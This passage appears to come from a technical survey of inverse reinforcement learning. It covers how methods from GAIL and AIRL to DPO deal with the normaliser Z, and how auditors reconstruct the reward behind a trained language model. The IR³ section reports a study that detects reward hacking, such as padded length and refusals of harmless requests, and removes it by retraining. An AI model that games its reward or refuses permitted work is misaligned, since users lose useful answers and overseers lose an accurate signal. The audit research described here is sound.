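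If the cost function can represent the demonstrator, the discriminator's loss and the likelihood still have the same optimum. If it can't, their optima may differ even with unlimited data. Suppose the model must assign a cost of 0 to A and a shared cost k to B, C and D. Maximum likelihood gives k ≈ 1.77 and the correct probability of 0.662 for A. With the skewed proposal, the discriminator gives k ≈ 1.97, which raises A's probability to 0.705. Its fitted Z is 1.51, while the true normaliser of those costs is 1.42, so the values of exp(−c)/Z sum to only 0.94. With the uniform proposal, the two methods agree in this example. The cost learned by a misspecified model can therefore depend on the policy that supplied the comparison samples.

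The equivalence also doesn't cover guided cost learning exactly as it ran on the robot, where the stand-in was a fitted Gaussian.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (2016), or GAIL, uses an unrestricted discriminator without q. It classifies pairs of states and actions instead of whole trajectories. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives what the method optimises. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted. For a fixed policy, the best discriminator satisfies

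log D − log(1 − D) = log d_demo(s, a) − log d_policy(s, a)

With this discriminator, the value of the game is −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. Training the policy against this discriminator therefore brings the policy's visit frequencies closer to the demonstrator's.

The discriminator learns a log density ratio rather than a cost. As with a ranking loss that omits log q, the differences between trajectories shrink as the policy improves. When the policy matches the demonstrator, D is ½ everywhere and carries no information about the objective. Finn, Christiano and colleagues conclude that the cost stays implicit in the discriminator and can't be recovered, so GAIL discards the discriminator and keeps the policy.

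If the discriminator classified whole trajectories, the lost information could be recovered by adding log q(τ) to the log odds, which gives log p(τ) = −c(τ) − log Z. This is harder in GAIL because its discriminator classifies state-action pairs. The density d_policy(s, a) is the policy's action probability times the frequency of its visits to s. The action probability is known from the policy, but the visit frequency depends on the dynamics and on every route to s.

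### From trajectories to single transitions

Fu, Luo and Levine's adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (2018), or AIRL, puts the policy's probabilities back into the discriminator but still classifies single transitions rather than whole trajectories. A 1,000-step trajectory gives a trajectory discriminator one labelled example and a transition discriminator 1,000. Long trajectories are also often too easy to classify, as with the ranking loss.

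Kang derives the method as follows, where f is a learned score for each step and has the opposite sign to a cost:

1. For equal numbers of demonstrations and policy samples, the best classifier's log odds are log p_demo(τ) − log p_policy(τ).
2. Model the demonstrations' density as the probability of the starting state and transitions, times exp(Σ f(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)), divided by a normaliser. The policy's density has the same starting-state and transition probabilities, times the product of its action probabilities π(aₜ|sₜ).
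3. The shared factors cancel, which leaves log odds of Σ [f(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) − log π(aₜ|sₜ)] plus a constant that contains log Z.
4. Keep the contribution of a single step and drop the constant. The discriminator for a transition from s to s′ is then

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / [exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a|s)]

Training alternates between updating this discriminator and updating the policy, whose reward is log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π. The average of −log π under the policy is its entropy, so the policy again maximises expected score plus entropy.

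The fourth step doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. Kang explains that an exact classifier for one transition would have to account for every time and history that could have produced it. He defends the step because it gives the right objective for the policy. It also gives the discriminator a gradient of the same form as in maximum causal entropy learning, once a local approximation based on the current policy replaces the intractable distribution over trajectories.

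The table shows what the shortcut changes in the two-choice version of the running example. It gives the learned cost, −f, for unlimited data and an unrestricted f. The policy chooses uniformly in the third column and matches the demonstrator in the fourth.

| Choice | True cost | Learned with uniform policy | Learned with matching policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First left | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| First right | 2 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
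| Left, then left | 0 | −0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left, then right | 1 | 0.72 | 1.31 |
| Right, then left | 0 | 1.72 | 0.05 |
| Right, then right | 3 | 4.72 | 3.05 |

With a matching policy, the steps of A, B, C and D add up to 0.41, 1.41, 2.41 and 5.41, which are the true costs plus log Z. With the uniform policy, C's total is 4.26 above A's instead of 2. The uniform policy goes right more often than the demonstrator, and the transition discriminator counts that difference at both the first and second choices. A trajectory discriminator that includes q would learn the right differences under either policy. AIRL's learned score therefore depends on the policy, and it describes the demonstrator only once the policy matches the demonstrator's. Kang also warns that the policy may never match, since the alternating updates can fail to converge or settle on a poor solution.

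Even with a matching policy, the cost of each step is wrong. The learned f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability, which combines the immediate cost with the prospects after the move. AIRL tries to separate the two by giving f the form

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g is meant to be the reward and γ is the discount factor. When the separation succeeds, h(s) equals the soft value of the state up to a constant. In the two-choice example without discounting, the soft value is the logarithm of the remaining sum from the backward pass, which at the start is log Z. Each state is thus a context with its own normaliser, and h is a network that learns its logarithm. Kang proves that the separation is unique under narrow conditions, including deterministic transitions and a true reward that depends only on the state.

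### One family of losses

Noise-contrastive estimation and importance sampling are both special cases of a more general loss. Martino sets it out in a review that credits much of the theory to earlier work. Let r(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/(Z q(τ)) be the model's estimate of the density ratio p/q. The loss is

J = −(mean of h₁(r) over demonstrations) + (mean of h₂(r) over samples from q)

where h₁ and h₂ are increasing functions with h₂′(v) = v h₁′(v). This condition makes the correct model a stationary point. In the gradient, each trajectory's contribution contains the factor (p/q) h₁′(r) − h₂′(r), which is zero when r = p/q. Z can therefore be a free parameter for any such pair of functions.

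Each pair also gives an estimate of Z when the cost is fixed. The table uses the true costs, the ten demonstrations from before (seven A's, two B's and one C) and ten samples from the skewed proposal. In the fourth column, the samples occur in exactly the proposal's proportions, with one A, one B, one C and seven D's. In the last column, all ten are D. The importance weight w is exp(−c)/q. The true Z is 1.51.

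| h₁(v) | h₂(v) | Estimate of Z | Matching samples | All D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log v | v | Importance sampling: mean of w over samples | 1.51 | 0.01 |
| log(v/(1+v)) | log(1+v) | Noise-contrastive estimation: optimal bridge sampling | 1.56 | 0.22 |
| −1/v | log v | Reverse importance sampling: 1 / (mean of 1/w over demonstrations) | 5.04 | 5.04 |
| −1/√v | √v | (Mean of √w over samples) / (mean of 1/√w over demonstrations) | 1.68 | 0.24 |
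| v | v²/2 | (Mean of w² over samples) / (mean of w over demonstrations) | 1.47 | 0.00001 |

For the first row, minimising J over Z and substituting the result gives the importance-sampled loss, mean cost plus log Ẑ, apart from a constant. If Z is kept as a separate parameter, the loss contains the mean weight divided by Z instead of the logarithm of the mean weight, so even a small batch gives an unbiased gradient for a given Z. However, Z must then be updated as the cost changes.

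Bridge sampling uses both sets of trajectories. For almost any positive function b,

Z = (mean of b(τ) exp(−c(τ)) over samples from q) / (mean of b(τ) q(τ) over samples from the model)

because both means contain the same sum, Σ b(τ) exp(−c(τ)) q(τ), and the one below the line also contains a factor 1/Z. Setting b = 1/q gives ordinary importance sampling. Setting b = exp(c) gives reverse importance sampling, which uses only the demonstrations and fails here because none of them is a D. The optimal choice is one over the density of the pool, exp(−c)/Z and q mixed in proportion to the sample sizes. Physicists know this version as Bennett's acceptance-ratio method and use it to estimate differences in free energy.

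For a fixed cost function, noise-contrastive estimation gives the same estimate of Z as optimal bridge sampling. The optimal Z in the adversarial discriminator is this same estimate with equal sample sizes. When all ten samples are D, the demonstrations raise the estimate from 0.01 to 0.22. But the bridge identity requires the demonstrations to come from the model with the current cost, and during training they don't. This is why the estimate for the flat cost is 5.25 instead of 4.

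The classifier's loss also can't fall below zero, because both of its terms are non-negative, whereas the importance-sampled loss has no lower bound. If a demonstrated trajectory never appears among the samples, its cost can keep falling under the classifier's loss, but the gradient with respect to that cost shrinks as the predicted probability that the trajectory is a demonstration approaches one.

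Other classification losses, such as squared error, also work if they are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that the true probability is the unique best prediction. Martino's counterexample is a penalty of 1/η for demonstrations and 1/(1 − η) for samples. With ten times as many samples as demonstrations, minimising this loss gives an estimate of Z that is too low by a factor of about √10, or 3.2. Correcting for that factor gives the geometric mean of the importance-sampling and reverse estimates.

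The ranking loss doesn't have the form of J, because it scores sets of trajectories. Its link to importance sampling is more direct. For a demonstration τ₀ and K negatives, −log P(0) equals

c(τ₀) + log[(1/(K+1)) Σ w(τₖ)] + terms that don't depend on θ

where the sum includes τ₀. This is the importance-sampled loss for one demonstration, with the demonstration itself added to the samples and weighted as if it had come from q. Guided cost learning instead weights its added demonstrations by an estimate of the whole pool's density. Weighting by q alone gives a biased estimate of Z, but with unlimited demonstrations the ranking loss still has its optimum at the correct cost.

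## How the estimators compare with limited samples

The importance-sampled likelihood, the binary classifier and the ranking loss can all train the same cost function on the same demonstrations and proposal samples. In the table, each update uses B demonstrations, with M proposal samples for the first two losses and K negatives per demonstration for the ranking loss.

| | Importance-sampled likelihood | Binary contrast | Ranking contrast |
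|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of q | Density up to a constant factor, which may differ between prompts | Density up to a single constant factor, which the fitted Z absorbs | Same as importance sampling |
| Bias | log Ẑ is too low on average for any finite M | None in the gradient for a given Z, but wrong costs if several prompts share one Z | None in the best cost, for any K |
| Prompts with different normalisers | A separate set of samples for each prompt | A separate Z for each prompt | Z cancels, but each prompt needs its own negatives |
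| Distant proposal | A few weights dominate, and the loss may have no minimum | The classifier separates the two sets and its gradient vanishes | Same as binary contrast |
| Cost evaluations per update | B + M | B + M | B(K + 1), or B + K if demonstrations share negatives |

The last row matters most for large networks. On a robot, collecting a trajectory usually takes far longer than scoring it.

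Importance sampling can estimate Z for any cost function, an advantage the table leaves out. The classifier's fitted Z is meant to be right only for the final cost function. Martino points out that estimates of Z for every parameter value can be reused with new data, because Z doesn't depend on the demonstrations.

### Which estimator has the lower variance

*Noise contrastive estimation* (Riou-Durand and Chopin, 2018) compares the binary classifier with the importance-sampled likelihood, which statisticians call Monte Carlo maximum likelihood. The results cover two situations.

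If the number of demonstrations N stays fixed while the number of samples M grows, both estimators approach the exact maximum-likelihood estimate. Their distance from that estimate shrinks like 1/√M, but the gap between the two estimators shrinks faster, like 1/M, so with enough samples the choice between them hardly matters. The proof requires the importance weights to have finite variance near the estimate. Riou-Durand and Chopin warn that the gap typically grows with N, so the estimators need more samples to agree when there are many demonstrations.

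If N and M grow together at a fixed ratio, the classifier's estimate never has a higher variance than the importance-sampled one. This holds for any ratio and any proposal that covers the model, provided that the samples are independent and the model is correct. The importance-sampled estimate also needs weights with a finite variance to have a normal limiting distribution, but the classifier's estimate doesn't.

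The reason lies in how much a single sample can count. With ρ = p/q, a proposal sample counts in proportion to ρ in the importance-sampled gradient. In the classifier's gradient it counts in proportion to

ρ / (1 + ρN/M)

which can't exceed M/N. Under the skewed proposal, for example, trajectory A has ρ = 6.6. When M = N, it counts as 6.6 in importance sampling but only 0.87 in the classifier.

The running example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose we know the costs of A to D up to a common factor θ, whose true value is 1, and draw one proposal sample per demonstration. The table gives the variance of the estimated θ as a multiple of the variance under exact maximum likelihood. The first two columns follow from Riou-Durand and Chopin's formulas, and the third from the information in each pair of a demonstration and a negative.

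| Trajectories and proposal | Importance sampling | Binary | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice, proposal equal to demonstrator | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One choice, uniform | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| One choice, skewed | 3.4 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Ten choices, uniform | 2,300 | 25 | 280 |

A multiple of 25 means the estimator needs 25 times as many demonstrations for the same precision. All three estimators do equally well with the ideal proposal. With other proposals, ranking does worse than the classifier because it compares each negative with only one demonstration, and many of those comparisons are uninformative. If all demonstrations share a large set of negatives, the ranking loss approaches the importance-sampled likelihood.

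More samples per demonstration narrow the gap. With ten, the figures for the skewed proposal fall to 1.24 for importance sampling and 1.22 for the classifier, but for the ten-choice driver they are still 233 and 8. All these figures are large-sample limits, and importance sampling may need many thousands of trajectories to approach its limit in the ten-choice case.

Riou-Durand and Chopin also ran a simulation with 1,000 observations from a three-dimensional Gaussian restricted to positive values, whose normaliser has no simple formula. They varied the spread of the proposal and used between 1 and 100 artificial points per observation. Importance sampling always had a higher mean squared error than the classifier, and the gap was largest with few artificial points or a badly chosen spread. Importance sampling was also more likely to return a covariance matrix that no Gaussian can have. Riou-Durand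 and Chopin recommend the classifier as the default method for models with an unknown normaliser.

### What carries over to trajectories

The variance result assumes independent samples. Separate runs of a fixed policy give independent trajectories, but successive steps of one run are not independent, so the result doesn't cover discriminators that classify single transitions. Riou-Durand and Chopin could not extend the proof to samples from Markov chains, although they expect the result to hold for those samples too.

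The result also requires the proposal to be fixed and chosen without using the demonstrations. Guided cost learning violates this condition because each new policy depends on a cost fitted to the demonstrations. The result therefore applies at most to a single round of fitting with the policy held fixed.

The assumption of a correct model is the hardest to defend for human demonstrators. When the model had to give B, C and D the same cost k, exact likelihood gave k ≈ 1.77. The classifier gave 1.97 with one sample per demonstration from the skewed proposal, and 1.80 with ten. This move towards the exact-likelihood value follows from the result for fixed N, which doesn't require a correct model. A large M therefore makes the classifier's estimate depend less on the proposal, even when the model is wrong.

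The ordering in the table above is only a prediction for inverse reinforcement learning. A direct test on trajectories would train the same cost network with each of the three losses, using the same demonstrations and proposal samples, and none of the experiments discussed here does this. Riou-Durand and Chopin's simulation has no actions or dynamics. Finn and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive proposals, while Mehrdad and colleagues compared methods that differ in both their negatives and their weight updates.

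### When the proposal is far away

Both approaches fail when ρ is large for demonstrations and small for nearly all proposal samples. For the ten-choice driver, a demonstration typically has a ρ of about 200 under the uniform proposal and 1.7 million under the skewed one.

When few samples resemble the demonstrations, importance sampling gives those few almost all the weight. The demonstration term of the gradient keeps its full weight, but the opposing term, an average over samples, effectively depends on very few trajectories. Training therefore takes large steps in unreliable directions, and the loss may have no minimum.

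The binary classifier multiplies each demonstration's gradient by 1/(1 + ρN/M). With M = N, this factor is about 0.005 under the uniform proposal and 0.0000006 under the skewed one, so training almost stops even if the costs are still wrong. The cap that lowers the classifier's variance also causes this slowdown.

The variance result does not apply to small samples, because it describes the exact minimum of the loss for large samples. In a small sample, a flexible cost function can separate the demonstrations from the proposal samples perfectly. Enlarging the cost differences then always lowers the loss, so no finite minimum exists. The learned cost function then depends on where the optimiser started and when it stopped.

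Uneven weights at least show up in the effective sample size, whereas someone could easily mistake a saturated classifier's nearly perfect accuracy for success.

### The ceiling on the ranking loss

The ranking loss has a further limit, which concerns how large a divergence between demonstrator and proposal it can reveal. For a demonstration τ₀ and K negatives, the correct model satisfies

log(K + 1) − loss = log ρ(τ₀) − log[(1/(K + 1)) Σ ρ(τₖ)]

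where the sum includes τ₀. The average of log ρ(τ₀) is the divergence KL(p‖q). The average of the last logarithm is itself a Kullback–Leibler divergence, between candidate sets that contain a demonstration and sets drawn entirely from q, so it can't be negative. On average, therefore,

log(K + 1) − loss ≤ KL(p‖q)

The left-hand side is a common estimate of the divergence. Since the loss is never negative, the estimate can't exceed log(K + 1), however far apart the distributions are.

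With ten negatives the ceiling is 2.4. The true divergence for the ten-choice driver is 5.3 under the uniform proposal and 14.4 under the skewed one, so the loss is close to zero and nearly the same under both. Raising the ceiling to the true divergence would take about 200 negatives for the uniform proposal and 1.7 million for the skewed one. Chatterjee and Diaconis's threshold for importance sampling gives roughly the same sample sizes.

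With unlimited demonstrations, the minimum of the loss is still at the correct cost, despite the ceiling. But near the ceiling, large changes in the cost hardly change the loss, so a limited sample can't locate that minimum precisely.

### Making the classification harder

One remedy, which Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann proposed in 2020, is to place intermediate distributions between the demonstrator and the proposal. With one intermediate distribution m,

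log(p/q) = log(p/m) + log(m/q)

A separate classifier learns each term, and each classifier has an easier density ratio to estimate than a single classifier would. For the ten-choice driver with the uniform proposal, let m be the maximum-entropy model with all costs halved. The divergence of 5.3 is then replaced by two smaller ones, 0.9 between p and m and 2.4 between m and q. Adding log q to the learned log ratio gives −c − log Z, as before.

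This choice of m requires the true cost, so in practice the intermediates have to come from samples, for instance by averaging the actions of a demonstration and a proposal trajectory. The averaged actions may lead to states that neither trajectory visits, and errors from the separate classifiers add up.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning*, use noise instead. They train a model of an environment by having it pick the true next state out of a set, and they note that the model may learn poor representations when the negatives are too easy to rule out. Their remedy has three steps:

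1. Choose a schedule of noise levels β between 0 and 1.
2. At each level, multiply every candidate, true or negative, by √(1 − β) and add Gaussian noise with variance β.
3. Average the ranking loss over all levels, with part of the network shared between them.

Suppose the true states have mean 1, the negatives have mean 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1. Without noise, the divergence is 50, far above any practical ceiling. Adding noise reduces it to 4.1 at β = 0.1 and to 0.5 at β = 0.5, so the noisier levels still provide a gradient when the clean level has saturated.

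Gao and colleagues apply the method to environment dynamics, and their benchmark measures how well the resulting agents perform on control tasks. Using the method to learn costs would raise a new problem, because each noise level has its own cost function and only the one without noise describes the demonstrator. Training at the noisier levels helps only to the extent that what the shared part of the network learns there transfers to the noiseless cost function.

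### How exact Z has to be

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tested the effect of a better estimate of Z in language-model training. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal mathematics automatically. Their target distribution keeps the base model's correct proofs, with their relative probabilities, and removes everything else:

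p(y) = π_base(y) v(y) / Z

Here v(y) is 1 if Lean accepts proof y and 0 otherwise, so Z is the base model's success rate on the problem. The standard version of the method estimates Z during training from four responses per problem. A version that computes Z in advance from 128 base-model responses per problem showed no clear advantage.

The training rule explains part of this result. Each response's reward is (p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, capped at an upper limit, where π is the current model and α controls the trade-off between variety and accuracy. The average reward of the other responses to the same problem is then subtracted. An error in Z multiplies p(y) by the same factor for every response to a problem, so below the cap it changes the problem's weight in training but not which responses the training favours. A tenfold error in Z changes this weight by only 0.2% at α = 0.999, but by a factor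 of 5.6 at α = 0.25. If all four responses are wrong, their rewards are equal and the subtraction leaves zero, so the error has no effect.

Success rates are also comparatively easy to estimate. The base model's average success rate on the 200 test problems was 55%. For a problem with that rate, estimating Z from four base-model responses gives a typical error of about 45%, and using 128 responses reduces the error to 8%. The relative variance of a single sample is 0.8, compared with about 1,150 for the ten-choice driver under a uniform proposal.

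Recovering a cost demands more of the estimate of Z than training a policy against a known verifier, where Z stays fixed for each problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, Z changes with the cost, and its gradient determines which trajectories should be given a higher cost. Poor samples can therefore change the direction of the cost update as well as its size. Kruszewski and colleagues also judged the result by the proofs their models produced, and a policy can perform well even if its cost is wrong on other trajectories. Their experiment shows that a rough Z can be enough to train a policy on a known reward, but not how accurate Z must be to learn an unknown one.

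### Normalising over actions at each state

Some methods avoid a sum over trajectories by normalising over the actions available at each state. Write Q(s, a) for the soft value of taking action a in state s, which combines the immediate cost with the prospects afterwards. For deterministic transitions without discounting,

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over actions

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

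c(s, a) = V(s′) − Q(s, a)

For the driver who makes ten choices, computing the policy takes ten sums of four terms instead of one sum over about a million trajectories. IQ-Learn (2021) learns Q directly from demonstrations and then calculates the reward from it. Maximum-likelihood methods from 2022 and 2023 fit a separate reward function, choosing the one whose soft-optimal policy makes the demonstrated actions most likely.

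The difficulty shifts to estimating V. In the two-choice version of the running example, V at the start is 0.412, which is log Z. The value of going right first is Q = −1.951, and V at the right-hand state is 0.049, so the formula recovers the correct cost of 2. If the network's estimate of V at that state is 0.5 too high, the recovered cost is 2.5. Any error in V at a state therefore passes directly into the recovered cost of the step leading to it.

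The demonstrations alone do little to prevent such errors. Adding the same constant to Q for every action in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so fitting action probabilities one state at a time amounts to copying the demonstrator. To turn Q into a useful cost, the method also needs the links between successive states and further constraints on the reward. If transitions are random, it must average V(s′) over possible next states, which requires samples or a model of the dynamics. With continuous actions, the sum over actions becomes an integral that may need approximating.

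### Inferring a goal instead of a cost

Another way to avoid estimating Z is to restrict the possible objectives. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, assume that the demonstrator wants to reach some state g. The reward for a step is then proportional to the probability that it leads to g, and the only unknown is g itself. Bayes' rule gives

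p(g|τ) ∝ p(g) exp(total reward of τ for goal g) / Z_g

Each goal has its own normaliser, and leaving it out favours goals that are easy to reach. Suppose a trajectory earns the same reward for two goals that are equally likely beforehand, with normalisers of 4 and 1.5. The second goal's correct posterior probability is 73%, because few other trajectories would have scored as well on it. Without the normalisers, it would be 50%. Wantlin and colleagues prove that an earlier method, the forward-backward representation, can imitate the wrong policy because it omits the normalisers.

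Their own method learns the posterior from simulated examples:

1. Train a policy to reach many goals, choosing rarely visited states as new goals.
2. Run the policy towards a known goal and record the trajectory.
3. Train a network to predict the goal from the trajectory.
4. Given a single new demonstration, infer its goal with the network and run the policy towards that goal.

The network does not need Z_g, because the simulated trajectories already reflect how hard each goal is to reach. This works only if the policy is close to the maximum-entropy optimum for every goal. The network's prior p(g) also comes from the goals used to train the policy.

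In simulated tasks such as guiding a four-legged robot or pushing an object, the method imitated experts better than the forward-backward representation and a rule that copies the action from the nearest demonstrated state. The experts were trained with contrastive goal-reaching methods, which suits the assumption. Wantlin and colleagues therefore added three tasks with ordinary rewards, in which the four-legged robot ran forward, jumped or flipped. Their method again did better than the earlier methods, once the goal included the position and velocity of the robot's body. None of the baselines was an importance-sampled or contrastive estimator of a general cost.

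The method needs a simulator to practise in, and Wantlin and colleagues acknowledge that not every reward describes a goal. Two taxi drivers may head for the same address while one avoids tolls and the other saves time. Goal inference can identify the address but not how each driver weighs tolls against time, which a taxi firm would need to know to recommend routes.

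## Recovering and training rewards for language models

Auditors use inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the reward that shaped an existing language model, and developers use it to turn demonstrations into a reward for training a new one. Here a trajectory is a prompt x with a response y, and the papers use rewards R instead of costs. Anyone with a model's weights can compute the exact probability of a response, but each prompt has its own set of possible responses and therefore its own normaliser.

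### A normaliser for every prompt

Developers often train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's choices between responses, then train the language model to score highly on it. A penalty keeps the trained model π close to its starting model π₀. For each prompt, training maximises

E_π[R(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

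π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses to x. Solving this formula for R and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*), which is highest when π = π*.

Relative entropy learning uses the same form, with a baseline policy in place of the starting model. As an example, let A to D be four responses to one prompt, whose rewards are the negatives of their earlier costs. The starting model is the skewed proposal, and β is 1.

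| Response | Starting model | Reward | Trained model | log(π*/π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.645 | 1.86 |
| B | 0.1 | −1 | 0.237 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.1 | −2 | 0.087 | −0.14 |
| D | 0.7 | −5 | 0.030 | −3.14 |

Each log ratio is 1.86 above the reward, because log Z(x) is −1.86. The ratios therefore give the correct differences in reward between responses, but they don't determine the reward's level or scale. If the reward for every response to this prompt were 10 lower, the change in Z(x) would cancel the difference and the trained model would be the same. Doubling both R and β would also leave the model unchanged, so an auditor who doesn't know β can recover only R/β.

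### Cancelling the normaliser with two responses

Two responses to the same prompt share Z(x), so subtracting their rewards removes it:

R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) = β log[π*(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)]

For A and C, the right-hand side is 1.86 + 0.14 = 2, which is the difference in their rewards.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on this cancellation. It assumes that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Replacing the reward difference with the right-hand side above gives a probability that depends only on the policy and its starting model. DPO then trains the policy to maximise the probability of people's recorded choices, without a separate reward model or an estimate of Z(x).

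*rePIRL* warns that the policy's log ratio is a biased reward for further training because it lacks β log Z(x). The missing term is the same for every response to a prompt, so omitting it doesn't change which of those responses training favours. But omitting it can mislead anyone who compares scores between prompts, for example to find the responses with the highest reward in a dataset.

The log ratio also gives little information about responses that nobody compared. Zeng (2025) notes in *Aligning Human and AI Systems* that DPO can produce a policy that generates responses its starting model never would. The loss approaches zero if the policy almost never produces the rejected responses but still sometimes produces the preferred ones. The rest of the probability can go to any other responses. The RLHF objective prevents this because its penalty is infinite for a policy that can produce a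 response the starting model can't.

DPO can also learn from demonstrations by treating them as preferred over samples from the starting model. With unlimited data, the trained policy weights each response's starting probability by the ratio of the demonstrator's probability to the starting model's, raised to the power 1/β. If the starting model chooses equally between two responses and the demonstrator chooses the first 73% of the time, DPO matches the demonstrator when β = 1. When β = 0.1, the odds of the first response are e¹⁰ instead of the demonstrator's e, so the policy chooses it almost every time.

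### The first reconstructions

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to make two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) less toxic, then tried to reconstruct the reward from the trained models. A toxicity classifier had supplied the reward, so they knew the true reward.

To recover it, they paired non-toxic responses from the trained model with toxic responses from the starting model. A linear layer on top of the starting model's internal representation scored each response. If x is the non-toxic response's score minus the toxic response's score, the loss was −x for a correctly ordered pair and −2x for a wrongly ordered one. This is a maximum-margin method, which needs no normaliser. As in MO-IRL, scaling up the weights can keep lowering the loss, so the method also needs a limit on the weights or a stopping rule.

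The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. Both were slightly more accurate than the true reward used in training, so accuracy on these labels doesn't measure how closely a recovered reward matches it.

The choice of pairs is a bigger problem for auditing. Because Joselowitz and colleagues selected the pairs by toxicity, a classifier trained on them would learn about toxicity even if RLHF had rewarded something else. An auditor who doesn't know the objective can't select pairs this way.

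Many rewards can fit the same pairs, and two later methods address this ambiguity. *Learning from Failures* (2025) concentrates on pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly or with little confidence, because these rule out more of the candidate rewards. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) recovers a probability distribution over rewards, which narrows as evidence accumulates. It also flags prompts unlike the training data, where an auditor shouldn't trust the inferred reward. Training a model on the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward.

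### Contrastive reconstruction in IR³

IR³, which Beigi and colleagues designed to detect reward hacking, doesn't need labels to reconstruct the reward. Reward hacking means gaining a high score by means that the designers did not intend, such as padding answers because the reward model favours length. The reconstruction has two steps:

1. For each prompt, sample one response from the trained model, called the expert, and four from its starting model.
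2. Train a separate network to pick out the expert's response, using a softmax over the five scores.

This is the ranking loss for a model defined relative to the proposal, so both Z(x) and the starting model's probabilities cancel. Like any ranking loss, it determines the scores only up to a constant. Beigi and colleagues prove that this constant can differ between prompts, so the loss determines the reward only up to a function f(x) of the prompt. The proof sets β to 1, so in general the network learns R/β.

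To test the method, they trained Llama-2-7B on each of five existing reward models, so they could compare each reconstruction with the true reward. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Both rewards ordered pairs of responses the same way 84% to 88% of the time, and the top tenths of their rankings overlapped by 89% to 93%.

Adding data helped more than adding negatives. Increasing the dataset from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89. With 50,000 pairs, going from one negative per prompt to sixteen raised it only from 0.86 to 0.90.

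Beigi and colleagues then used the recovered reward to train new policies from the starting model. The table compares these policies with those from two methods that learn directly from the expert's responses. GPT-4 judged which response was better.

| Policy | Divergence from expert | True reward | Win rate against expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation of expert responses | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
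| Trained on the recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Expert | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

The policy trained on the recovered reward achieved about 94% of the expert's gain in true reward. Its low divergence from the expert (0.024) is weaker evidence of a match, because the starting model's divergence is also low (0.046). These values are probably averages per token. If 0.046 applied to whole responses, a judge could prefer the expert to the starting model at most 65% of the time, but the expert won about 82% of the comparisons. Over a 200-token response, 0.024 per token adds up to 4.8, so the trained policy may still differ noticeably from the expert.

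### Finding and removing reward hacking

To find out what the recovered reward favours, Beigi and colleagues split it into parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. The last layer of the reward network is linear, so each feature adds a separate amount to the score. The diagnosis works as follows:

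1. Collect 100 to 500 responses that people have already identified as reward hacking.
2. Compute how much each feature adds to the reward of these responses on average.
3. Flag features whose average contribution is positive and more than two standard deviations above the usual level.
4. Split the reward into a hacking part, which contains the flagged features, and a clean part, which contains the rest.

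They tested three kinds of hacking: excessive length, refusal of harmless requests, and a synthetic case in which a known second reward measured true quality. For length, they flagged 22 features, which covered wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. Given one hacked and one ordinary response, the hacking score ranked the hacked one higher 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the reward that the model had been optimising.

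The most effective repair in the synthetic case was to retrain the model on the clean part minus a multiple of the hacking part. This raised true quality from 3.52 to 4.38 and reduced the gap between the optimised reward and true quality from 1.86 to 0.41. The best competing method, InfoRM, reached a true quality of 3.95 and a gap of 1.08. In the refusal test, the same repair reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose slightly.

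IR³ can show which features drive a known kind of hacking, but the diagnosis needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what the hacking looks like. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against unanticipated kinds.

### When a reconstruction reveals the training objective

A reconstructed reward describes how the expert differs from its starting model on the sampled prompts. Retraining on it can't prove that the expert had the same objective, because any expert π_E can be recovered this way. If the reward is log(π_E/π₀) and β = 1, the best policy is π₀ × (π_E/π₀) = π_E, even if the expert learned by copying text and never received a reward. The comparison with known reward models is therefore better evidence for IR³.

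The log ratio equals R/β only if training reached the optimum. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two responses, their rewards differ by 2, and β is 1. The fully trained model would give the better response 88% of the time. If training stops when the model gives it 70% of the time, the reconstructed difference is only 0.85. Training may also progress further on some prompts than on others, which would make some parts of the objective look less important than they were.

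The auditor also needs the right starting model. Developers often fine-tune a model on written examples before RLHF begins. If the only available comparison model is from before that stage, the log ratio is the sum of two changes:

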